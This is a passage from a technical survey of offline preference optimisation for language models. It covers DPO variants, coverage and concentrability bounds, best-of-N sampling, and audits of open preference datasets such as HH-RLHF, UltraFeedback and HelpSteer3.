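DPO and $\chi$PO are level in the first row, which uses standard settings for DPO. $\chi$PO does better when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker, and at $\beta=0.005$ DPO collapses. During the two-pass runs, DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while $\chi$PO kept improving before levelling off. $\chi$PO also stayed much closer to the reference policy than DPO did at the same $\beta$.

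So the experiment mainly shows that $\chi$PO is harder to misconfigure, though it still dropped to 48.0% after four passes. As with HyPO, the stronger penalty may help for reasons unrelated to coverage. The TL;DR comparisons also didn't come from the reference policy.

### Does a supervised loss make DPO pessimistic?

An even simpler proposal is to keep the DPO loss and add a supervised term that rewards the policy for giving high probability to responses from a fixed distribution, such as the reference policy. Liu and colleagues claim a single-policy guarantee for this method in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024). Huang and colleagues dispute that the guarantee applies to language models.

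The argument begins with a softer version of the max-min rule. Instead of excluding rewards that fit the comparisons badly, it charges them for the poor fit:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r}\;\Big\{\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the usual reward-model loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. This rule has a single-policy guarantee. To make it practical, Liu and colleagues swap the order of optimisation, so that the maximisation over policies sits inside the minimisation over rewards. The inner problem then has the same exact solution that DPO uses, and substituting it leaves the DPO loss plus a supervised term.

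The two orders are equivalent if the set of rewards is convex, meaning that the average of any two rewards in the set is also in it. The set is convex for linear rewards but generally not for neural networks of a fixed design.

The four-response example shows why the order matters. Suppose again that neither rare response appears in the data. With the maximum on the outside, the policy must hedge against both candidate rewards. After the swap, the procedure first picks one reward and then returns the best policy for it. The two candidates tie, and the supervised term doesn't separate them either, so the procedure can return exactly the DPO policy that writes Bad 93.7% of the time.

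If the class also contained the average of the two candidates, the procedure would choose that average, which gives Safe, Best and Bad a reward of 0.5 each. The resulting policy would produce Safe 83% of the time and Best and Bad 8% each, for an average true reward of 0.50. The procedure therefore fails here because the class is not convex.

The counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but not usefulness in practice. It has only two candidate rewards, and it depends on an unlucky dataset and a tie that breaks the wrong way. A large network can represent many intermediate rewards, so it may behave more like the convex case. Researchers also disagree about a closely related analysis in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Huang and colleagues credit it with a single-policy guarantee for linear models, but Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization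 in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, read its bound as still containing an all-policy term.

### When nobody knows the data distribution

Both $\chi$PO and DPO with a supervised loss require at least a rough estimate of how likely each response was under the data distribution. Often that estimate is unavailable. In UltraFeedback, the responses came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, whose probabilities aren't public. A penalty on the ratio to the reference policy then discourages responses that are rare under the reference policy, which may not be the ones that are rare in the data.

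Barla and colleagues get around this by using disagreement between models as the sign of poor coverage. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into $L$ equal parts and trains a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) on each. The training loss is DPO's with a small shift that makes each adapter more cautious about how much better a winner is. PEPO then combines the resulting policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_L$ by taking the lowest probability for each response:

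$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;w_\ell(x)\,\pi_\ell(y\mid x)$$

The weights $w_\ell(x)$ put the policies on a common scale. A response gets a high probability only if all the adapters give it one. In the A, B and C example, C's two lucky wins could be in at most two parts of the data. With three adapters, at least one would be trained on a part with no wins to raise C's probability.

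Nobody can compute this distribution because normalizing it would require a sum over all responses, but PEPO can still sample from it. It draws responses from one adapter until it accepts one, and it is less likely to accept a response when the other adapters' estimates for it are lower. This is slow for prompts on which the adapters' estimates differ. In their larger experiments, Barla and colleagues use a faster approximation that takes the minimum at each token.

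The guarantee depends only on the comparator's coefficient and requires no knowledge of the data distribution. However, it treats every prompt and response separately, and the bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses. There are roughly $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound is meaningless at that length. The theorem would also require at least 7,500 adapters, but two or three worked best in the experiments.

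For the KL-regularised objective $J_\beta$, Barla and colleagues also prove a bound of order $C_{\max}/(\beta N)$, which shrinks faster with $N$ than the usual bound of order $\sqrt{C/N}$. Here $C_{\max}$ is the comparator's largest ratio, and both bounds omit the factors for problem size. The rate improves because an objective is flat near its maximum, so a small error in the reward lowers the objective by only about the square of that error. Halving the loss then takes twice as much data instead of four times as much. The gain is largest when $\beta$ is large, which is also when the policy moves least from the reference policy.

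On AlpacaEval 2.0, the models trained on UltraFeedback had these win rates against their starting models, with each method stopped at its best point:

| Model | PEPO | $\chi$PO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% (1.5) | 70.7% (1.6) | 69.7% (1.6) |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% (1.2) | 82.8% (1.3) | 72.4% (1.6) |

PEPO clearly won, and its performance levelled off with further training, while DPO's rose and then fell. Because the theorem has so little to do with text, these results are better evidence for PEPO than the guarantee is. They don't show that pessimism is the cause, because combining several models can help for other reasons. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so developers can't easily start another stage of training from it. Barla and colleagues consider the main open problem to be finding a method that works for general policies without requiring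 knowledge of the data distribution.

### Missing responses and the choice of $\beta$

Huang and colleagues ask whether overoptimisation happens because the data contain too little information or because algorithms use it badly. In the four-response example, both causes contribute. No algorithm can reliably find the best response when it is missing from the data, but a pessimistic algorithm can avoid doing worse than the safe response, which makes up half the data.

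The guarantee for $\chi$PO is also hard to use, because the ideal $\beta$ depends on the comparator's coefficient, which is unknown. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from the data. A default that ignores the coefficient gives a bound proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$, so a comparator with $C=100$ needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. In practice, developers would try several values and judge the outputs, but those judgements are new preference data, which a strictly offline method isn't supposed to need.

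### When preferences have no single scale

Everything so far assumes that each response has one true reward. If preferences are cyclic instead, there may be no best response. The usual substitute is the minimax winner, the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays each move a third of the time. No opponent beats a minimax winner more than half the time, counting a tie as half a win.

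Single-policy coverage is no longer enough to find such a policy. Huang and colleagues prove this with four responses, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Any two of $a$, $b$ and $c$ tie, while the results against $d$ follow one of two cases:

| Response | Against $d$ in case 1 | Against $d$ in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Ties | Always loses |
| $b$ | Always loses | Ties |
| $c$ | Always wins | Always loses |

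Always writing $a$ is a minimax winner in case 1, and always writing $b$ is one in case 2. If the data consist of $a$ and $b$ in equal shares, each of these policies has a coefficient of only 2. But annotators comparing $a$ with $b$ choose each half the time in both cases, so the learner can't tell from the data which case holds. Writing $d$ doesn't help either, since it always loses to $c$ in case 1.

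The best the learner can do is hedge, for example by writing $b$ half the time and $c$ and $d$ a quarter each. In either case, some opponent still beats that policy 62.5% of the time, and no amount of data improves on this. (The bound that Huang and colleagues state in their theorem is looser.)

With a single reward scale, a response's quality doesn't depend on what else exists, so the data need only cover the response itself. In this game, the quality of $a$ depends on how it fares against $d$, so the data must cover its opponents as well. Unilateral coverage requires this in full. It places a limit on the following ratio for every policy $\pi$ and every pair of responses, where $\pi_{\text{MW}}$ is the minimax winner:

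$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{MW}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

Since $\pi$ can be any policy in the class, this condition is at least as strong as all-policy coverage, so it faces the same difficulties with text.

Huang and colleagues show that somewhat weaker coverage is enough. Their iterative version of $\chi$PO fits a model that predicts which response wins each comparison, then improves the policy over many rounds by having it compete against its current self, with the chi-squared penalty applied throughout. The data don't have to cover every opponent, as long as some policy they cover well performs nearly as well against the trained policy as its toughest opponent would. But nobody can check that condition in advance, because it depends on the policy that training produces.

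## How large the coefficient is for real text, and whether it can be measured

The concentrability coefficient is often extremely large for language models, because small differences in token probabilities multiply over a response. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the data distribution does, it makes the whole response $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, times as likely, and at 400 tokens the factor is about 300 million.

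That is the ratio for a single response, and the average ratio can be far smaller. Suppose each token is a choice between two words. The data distribution picks them equally often, while the policy favours one, picking it 52.5% of the time. The response made up entirely of favoured words has a ratio of 17,000, but the policy hardly ever produces it, and the average ratio is only 1.6. If the data distribution instead picks the favoured word 95.2% of the time and the policy always picks it, the policy produces only one response, so the largest and average ratios are both 17,000. Length alone therefore doesn't make the average ratio large; the policy also has to move consistently in one direction.

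### The exponential of the KL divergence

The KL divergence shows how far a trained model has moved in this sense, and it puts a floor under the average-ratio coefficient. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so with the reference policy as the data distribution,

$$C_{\text{avg}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[e^{\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right]\;\ge\; e^{\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]}=e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

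In their HyPO experiments, Song and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 44.9 for the smaller of their two DPO-trained summarisers, so its coefficient relative to the reference policy is at least $3\times10^{19}$. The training set had 92,900 comparisons. If the reward model's mean squared error were 1/92,900, the bound on the error in the policy's value would be about 18 million reward units, which is too large to be useful.

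This divergence came from an ordinary training run. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so the KL divergence was at least 0.85 per token, or a factor of 2.3 in probability. When $\beta$ is small, ordinary rewards correspond to very large probability ratios. With $\beta=0.05$, a log-ratio of 45 is an implicit reward of only 2.2, and with a reward gap of that size, annotators pick the better response 90% of the time.

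However, the comparisons in this experiment didn't come from the reference policy, so the figure of $3\times10^{19}$ describes only how badly the reference policy covers the trained one. The coefficient relative to the actual data could be larger, or it could be smaller if training moved the model towards the summaries in the dataset.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-$N$ sampling improves responses without changing the model, by drawing $N$ responses from the reference policy and returning the one that a reward model scores highest. It can return a particular response $y$ to a prompt $x$ only if at least one of the $N$ draws produced it, which happens with probability at most $N\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The ratio of a response's probability under best-of-$N$ to its probability under the reference policy is therefore at most $N$, however long the response is.

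Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that best-of-N returns a response $y$ with probability exactly $F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$, where $F(y)$ is the chance that a random response scores no higher than $y$ and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. They also show that $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which many papers had used as the KL divergence, is only an upper limit. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, however large $N$ is. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that repeats among the $N$ draws are rare, as is usual for long text. Under the same condition, the average ratio is close to its upper limit of $N^2/(2N-1)$.

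| Policy | KL from the reference policy | Average-ratio coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | at most 3.2 | at most 32 |
| DPO, Pythia 1.4B | 44.9 | at least 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| DPO, Pythia 2.8B | 69.0 | at least 9 × 10²⁹ |

To move as far as the smaller DPO model did, best-of-N would need nearly $10^{20}$ samples per prompt.

A policy with a small coefficient can still be much better than the reference policy. If a perfect judge picks the best of 64 responses, a fresh draw from the reference policy beats that pick only when it is the best of all 65. Best-of-64 therefore wins about 98% of the time, though perhaps by small margins. A method with a single-policy guarantee, such as $\chi$PO, can use best-of-64 as its comparator. With 92,900 comparisons from the reference policy, $\sqrt{C/n}$ is about 0.02, before the constants and the exponential factor for near-certain preferences. The guarantee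 can therefore be useful even when the comparator is much better than the reference policy, provided that the comparator stays close to the reference policy.

A real reward model is not a perfect judge, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what its errors cost. Let $\varepsilon$ be its root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, $R$ the range of the reward and $C$ the comparator's average ratio. Once $N$ is larger than $C$ by a logarithmic factor, the shortfall against the comparator is at most of order

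$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term falls as more draws raise the chance of finding a response as good as the comparator's. The second term grows because more draws also produce more responses that the reward model overrates. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the second term is 0.08 at $N=64$. At $N=10{,}000$ it is 1, which is the whole range of the reward. For some problems the actual loss grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

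More computation can't remove the need for coverage. For any algorithm that relies on such a reward model and samples from the reference policy, there is a problem on which the shortfall is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Best-of-N doesn't always achieve that rate, because $N$ controls both how widely it searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model. An alternative uses rejection sampling to apply a chi-squared penalty, which limits the ratios however many samples it draws. On grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the alternative kept its gains.

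### Models that improve without a guarantee

The average ratio exceeds the number of comparisons in the summarisation dataset once the KL divergence passes 11.4. For a 400-token response, making each token 3% more likely is enough. Many preference-trained models probably exceed that divergence, including ones that improve. For example, Song and colleagues' chat model improved on AlpacaEval after DPO, although they don't report its KL divergence. Density ratios can't explain such improvements, so feature coverage, the training procedure, or both must explain them.

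Feature coverage could explain them because much of what changes a response's probability may not affect its reward. Suppose training teaches a model to open every answer with a greeting that the reference policy uses once in a million responses. If the rest of the answer stays the same, the coefficient is a million. But if greetings affect neither the annotators' preferences nor the reward model's scores, the reward model is as accurate as before.

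Gradient descent starts at the reference policy and usually stops after one or a few passes over the data, so it reaches only some of the policies that fit the comparisons. The policies it reaches may be much better than the worst case, but this depends on the training settings. In the $\chi$PO experiments, for example, DPO collapsed when $\beta$ was too small.

The gap between theory and practice may exist because the theory is too pessimistic. The coefficient has to allow for the worst arrangement of errors, which may not occur in practice. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in their best-of-N paper that their bounds may be conservative because mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality.

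The other reading is that these models are uncertified. A higher win rate shows that the model did better on the tested prompts, according to a particular judge. It doesn't bound how badly the reward model misjudges responses that rarely came up in the test. Both readings can be true, since a model can be good even if nobody can prove it from the training data. But a developer who relies on the first reading is assuming something about features or training that the comparisons don't establish.

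### Why the coefficient is hard to measure

A single-policy guarantee depends on the coefficient of the comparator, usually the best policy, which nobody can identify without knowing the true reward. The best KL-regularised policy's ratios can't exceed $e^{R/\beta}$, but with $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$ that limit is about 500 million, thousands of times the size of the summarisation dataset.

A policy's win rate gives a lower bound on its coefficient. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy which almost never beats a near-optimal one must cover the best policy badly. The bound is weak, though. By the paper's formula, a policy that wins 1% of comparisons against the best policy has a coefficient of at least 2.7, and one that wins one in 10,000 has a coefficient of at least 20. A high win rate also doesn't establish good coverage.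 The paper uses the result to choose which models should supply new training responses, using the model being trained in place of the unknown best policy.

The denominator of the ratio is often missing too, as it is for UltraFeedback, and substituting the reference policy gives a different coefficient.

Even with both probabilities available, sampling gives a poor estimate of the average ratio. Suppose the log-ratio is normally distributed over the trained policy's responses, with a mean of 45. Because the reference probabilities must sum to one, the variance must be twice the mean, which gives a standard deviation of about 9.5. The true coefficient is then $e^{90}$, or about $10^{39}$, and half of it comes from responses that together appear about once in $10^{21}$ samples. Any feasible sample would miss them, so the estimate would be far too low. Real log-ratios won't be exactly normal,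 but the same problem arises whenever rare responses dominate the average. The KL divergence is much easier to estimate because it averages logarithms. In this example, 1,000 samples would give a standard error of about 0.3.

### What can be measured instead

A large KL divergence means the coefficient relative to the reference policy is large, but a small one doesn't rule out a large coefficient. Suppose a policy writes one response 1% of the time, the reference policy writes it once in $10^{20}$ samples, and the two otherwise match. The KL divergence is only 0.4, yet the average ratio is $10^{16}$. More generally, Song and colleagues show that a given KL divergence allows a ratio as large as $e^{\mathrm{KL}/\pi(y\mid x)}$.

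**Feature covariance.** A developer can check coverage without response probabilities by running the compared responses through a network, recording their features, and testing whether the trained policy's responses lie in directions where the data vary. Song and colleagues use the average of $\phi(y)^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\phi(y)$ over the policy's responses, where $\Sigma_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top]$. This average equals the number of features if the policy matches the data distribution, and a much larger value indicates poor coverage. For comparisons, the developer should build the matrix from feature differences within pairs, as in $C_{\text{lin}}$.

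A coefficient estimated from feature covariance depends heavily on the choice of network. In any finite dataset, the features will hardly vary in some directions, and dividing by a variance near zero makes the estimate extremely large. In practice, the developer has to add a small constant to the variance in every direction, and the size of that constant can determine the result. The estimate also leaves out any property that matters to people but is missing from the features.

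Another approach is to fit several reward models to the comparisons and measure how much their scores differ on the trained policy's responses. For linear rewards, the range of estimates across all plausible weights is proportional to the policy's linear coefficient.

A few neural networks sample only a small part of that range, and they may share the same mistake. In the example with responses A, B and C, every model fitted to all 1,000 comparisons would raise C's score to the ceiling, so the models would agree and all be wrong by 5. Fitting them to separate parts of the data, as PEPO does, would expose that error, but not a bias shared by the whole dataset, such as annotators always preferring longer answers. Disagreement between models is therefore stronger evidence of poor coverage than agreement is of good coverage.

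**The coverage profile.** Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the average ratio with the share of responses whose ratio is large. For a target policy $\pi$ and a distribution $\mu$ that is supposed to cover it, the profile at level $N$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\Pr_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

In the example where one response has a ratio of $10^{18}$ but appears only 1% of the time, the profile at $N=1{,}000$ is 1%. The profile also gives a better error bound, which remains useful even when a few ratios are extreme. If the reward model is never wrong by more than $R$, responses with ratios of $N$ or more contribute at most $R\cdot\mathrm{Cov}_N$ to the error in the policy's value, and the rest contribute at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$.

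Chen and colleagues use the profile to measure how well a pretrained model covers good responses, and they prove that it governs whether best-of-$N$ succeeds on tasks with right and wrong answers. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data distribution kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, the profile predicted success better than the KL divergence did. The KL divergence also grew in proportion to sequence length, whereas the profile at the end of training did not.

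The profile could still show poor coverage for the summariser. If the summariser's log-ratios were normal, as assumed above, more than 99.9% of its responses would be over 100,000 times more likely under the summariser than under the reference policy, so the profile would be close to 1 even at a threshold of 100,000. The profile also has the same measurement problem as the coefficient, because it depends on the probabilities under both distributions. Chen and colleagues state that it can't be estimated in general when the data distribution's probabilities are unknown.

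They do offer a way to choose between saved versions of a model. For each candidate, they count how often each rival gives a response in the data at least $N$ times as much probability, and select the candidate whose highest count is lowest. This could help a developer choose a reference policy, but it doesn't show whether a set of comparisons covers the policy that training will produce.

The profile still treats two wordings of the same answer as different responses. For reasoning tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of final answers instead of whole chains of reasoning, which can only improve measured coverage. More generally, they call for "semantic" measures that account for what a model has learned to represent. Such a measure would ignore the harmless greeting but would need a reliable way to tell which differences are harmless.

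## What real preference datasets contain

Nobody can compute a concentrability coefficient for most preference datasets, so the best evidence about their coverage is usually which prompts and models the builders used, which comparisons they threw away, and who judged the responses. Five open datasets illustrate how these choices vary.

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with its models and picked one of two responses at each turn. Some chose the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful one. *UltraFeedback* (2023) replaced human annotators with GPT-4. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) used human annotators again, with specialists hired for science, code and languages other than English. TuluDPO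 combines more than seven earlier datasets, according to *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture disagreement between people in five countries.

| Dataset | Size and prompts | Responses shown | Models that wrote them | Judges | Filters and limits |
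|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 170,000 comparisons; crowdworkers' own messages | Two per turn | Anthropic models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | Crowdworkers, mostly in the US | No comparisons with the weakest preference; English only |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts from public datasets | Four | 17 models, including GPT-4 | GPT-4 | English only |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs; prompts from its source datasets | Two per pair | Many open and proprietary models | No record for each pair | About 12% not in English |
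| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs; prompts from real chatbot users | Two, from different models | 17 models popular in August 2024 | Three to five people per pair | No unsafe content, invalid responses or large disagreements |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons; fixed prompts and annotators' own | Four | Three deliberately varied responses and a default Llama response in the first turn | 3,603 people in five countries | Annotator training, attention tests and audits |

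### An audit of open datasets

Djuhera and colleagues compared TuluDPO and UltraFeedback with three other datasets: ORPO, a mixture of high-scoring pairs; HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3; and Code-Preference-Pairs, in which the losing response contains a deliberately inserted bug. They used a Llama model to label each prompt by task, difficulty and quality, and a separate reward model to score both responses and check whether the chosen one was better. They then ran DPO on each dataset with identical settings and tested the resulting models on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, maths and code.

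In the four general datasets, the reward model agreed with the recorded choice for only 70–80% of pairs. The other 20–30% aren't necessarily labelling errors, because InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other at about the same rate and many pairs are close calls. In HelpSteer2, for example, the two responses in most pairs received similar scores. The reward model also isn't entirely independent, because its training data included UltraFeedback.

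The researchers built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the five datasets. They kept well-written prompts whose chosen response had the higher reward score, dropped pairs with low-scoring chosen responses, and removed duplicates. The resulting 170,000 pairs did worse than TuluDPO on code and instruction following, so they added about 20,000 more pairs, mainly for maths, code and general questions. The table gives average benchmark scores.

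| Preference data | Size | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix | About 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

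UltraMix also had the highest average score on six other models. Some of its advantage may come from overfitting to the benchmarks, since the researchers revised the recipe after seeing scores on them. But the result shows that a dataset can shrink by 30% and become more useful.

It doesn't show that UltraMix has better coverage. Every pair in it came from an existing dataset, 81% of them from TuluDPO, so the recipe could remove misleading pairs and change the balance of tasks but couldn't add a response missing from all five sources. The audit measured prompt and label quality, and nobody involved estimated a concentrability coefficient.

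### Responses from other models

A dataset that draws on many models covers those models well. An equal mixture of 17 models keeps each model's largest ratio at 17 or below, however long the responses are, just as an equal mixture of two policies keeps each policy's largest ratio at 2 or below.

No such limit applies to a model outside the original pool of 17, which is usually the kind a developer wants to train. Djuhera and colleagues, for example, trained OLMo 2, SmolLM and Apertus models on UltraFeedback, which is older than all of them. HelpSteer3's responses average 1,695 characters, or roughly 400 tokens, and over that length small but consistent per-token differences in probability can produce enormous ratios. Preference training then moves the model further from the data, so even a model from the original pool may drift out of coverage.

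HH-RLHF also has this problem, and it is worse in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. The helpfulness comparisons include 44,000 of responses from Anthropic's initial model, 52,000 from rejection sampling (usually the best of 16 responses according to an early reward model), and 22,000 from models trained with RLHF. Of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, 42,000 used the initial model, which had no preference training, and none used the RLHF models.

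Anthropic also trained its reward models only on model-written text. On one human-written test case, the models scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections far above an honest admission of not knowing. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the mistake may have occurred because the training data contained no human-written text.

The mismatch between the models that wrote the responses and the models people train is well documented, but its size can only be inferred because the dataset builders didn't publish the probabilities needed to calculate it.

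### Two to four responses per prompt

When annotators see only a few responses to each prompt, unusual responses will probably be missing. A type of response that a model writes 5% of the time appears in about 10% of independently drawn pairs and 19% of sets of four. For each prompt, HelpSteer3 compares responses from only one of the 136 possible pairs of its 17 models, so the reward model has to generalize from other prompts to the remaining 135.

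The comparisons a dataset contains also depend on how responses are judged. When a person picks the best of four responses, as in Community Alignment, we learn that they preferred it to the other three, but not how those three compare. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scores all four responses, which ranks them except where scores tie. Djuhera and colleagues note that the choice of winner may be arbitrary when there is a tie.

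Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what DPO learns from the responses that do appear. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of winning and losing responses, and the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

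DPO therefore favours responses that win more often than they lose. For a response that never appears, the ratio of wins to losses is 0/0, so the data don't determine its probability. Pan and colleagues prove that a training step leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. This result is too simple for real networks, where responses share parameters, and in Song and colleagues' simulations DPO raised the probability of unseen responses. Both results still support Pan and colleagues' advice to check that a dataset contains good responses as well as clear preferences.

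### Candidates that are too alike

Collecting four responses doesn't help much if they are all of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens with 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. For each prompt, they prepared three responses, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one in between. They focused on two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey:

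- **Secular-rational or traditional:** an emphasis on reason and social change, or on religion and tradition.
- **Self-expression or survival:** an emphasis on individual autonomy, or on economic and physical security.

About 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each saw 20 of the prompts and chose among these three responses and a default one from Llama. In every country, people's average choices centred on the balanced response, but substantial numbers leaned towards each combination of values.

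The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to classify their answers. In English, all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants' scores were at least as far in that direction as the models' lowest scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival values.

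This comparison probably overstates how much people differ. Each participant saw only about seven prompts per dimension. Someone choosing at random among the three prepared responses would also average near the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the spread is noise. The main analysis also excludes choices of the default Llama response. Neither point explains why all 21 models lean the same way.

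Many datasets are made by drawing responses independently from one model. The most useful result for coverage is that only 15% of sets of four responses drawn this way contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. If every prompt were alike, it would take about 74 draws to have a 95% chance of getting at least one traditional response. Raising the temperature, which makes token choice more random, didn't reliably help, because different wording can still express the same values.

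### Asking for different responses

The models could write the missing responses, but rarely did so by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a single model to write all four responses in a set at once, using the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of that kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt didn't mention either value.

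One experiment tested whether deliberately varying the responses made preferences easier to learn. It used prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset with responses from 21 models, and GPT-4o acted as an annotator that always favoured one chosen value. Models fine-tuned on preferences between independently sampled responses, whether from one model or all 21, beat their originals only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on preferences between deliberately varied responses from one model won around 70–90% of the time.

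GPT-4o applied the same rule to every dataset, so the difference came from the candidate responses rather than the labels. It also judged the final models, so the test measures how well they learned the chosen value and doesn't show whether people would prefer them.

Section 3's simplest guarantee assumes independent draws from one distribution, which negatively correlated sampling deliberately avoids. This sampling method loses some coverage of what the model normally writes, but improves feature coverage by producing pairs that differ in ways people care about. Community Alignment's first turns partly avoid this trade-off by including one default Llama response among the four, so annotators also judge the model's ordinary behaviour. The sampling method also varies responses only according to the writing model's notion of diverse values, though responses can differ in many other ways.

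### Keeping only clear winners

Dataset builders often discard comparisons without a clear winner. HH-RLHF excludes comparisons for which the crowdworker gave the weakest available preference. HelpSteer3 keeps the three annotations that agree most and drops the pair if even those differ by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. Wang and colleagues release pairs that average out to a tie but don't train their reward models on them.

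Dataset builders have good reasons to discard pairs on which annotators disagree, since a large disagreement may mean that the annotators missed something. But discarding close calls removes the evidence that two responses are about equally good. Suppose three annotators judge each pair, and the builders keep it only if all three agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of $\Delta$ gives the better response odds of $e^{\Delta}$ with one annotator, but $e^{3\Delta}$ among unanimous verdicts, so every gap looks three times as large as it is. In the exact solution for KL-regularised training, this has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three.

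The filter also removes close pairs more often than lopsided ones. It keeps 25% of pairs whose responses are equally good, but 86% of pairs with a gap of 3. As a model improves, it has to choose between good responses more often, and this filter removes many of the comparisons that would help. HelpSteer3's actual rule is looser, so its effect should be smaller.

Djuhera and colleagues tested a related filter on the single-turn part of HelpSteer3. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps in reward score lowered average benchmark scores by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. Keeping every pair whose chosen response scored higher, however narrowly, raised them by 0.7 and 0.4 points. These differences are small, and the first filter also left less data, so they are only weak evidence that pairs with small gaps are valuable.

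### Narrow prompts and short conversations

Coverage depends on prompts as well as responses. In the four general datasets that Djuhera and colleagues audited, requests for information make up 38–51% of prompts, while editing, planning, brainstorming and role play each make up 1–6%. Role play is 1.5% of UltraFeedback, so if it made up 15% of a chatbot's use, it would be ten times as common there as in the data. This factor multiplies any mismatch in the responses.

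Most of the audited datasets are also 96–99% English. HelpSteer3 and Community Alignment are exceptions. About a fifth of HelpSteer3 is in 13 other languages, and 66% of Community Alignment's comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Both still leave out most of the world's languages.

The age of some prompts narrows the range further. HelpSteer3's code and multilingual prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users shared before April 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that people asked simpler questions in languages other than English at the time because the models handled those languages poorly.

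Safety filters also narrow the range of the data. HelpSteer3 excludes potentially unsafe prompts and responses, and the audit rated 95–98% of the data in the five datasets it examined as safe. Unlike HH-RLHF's adversarial conversations, such data contain few comparisons between refusing a dangerous request and complying with it.

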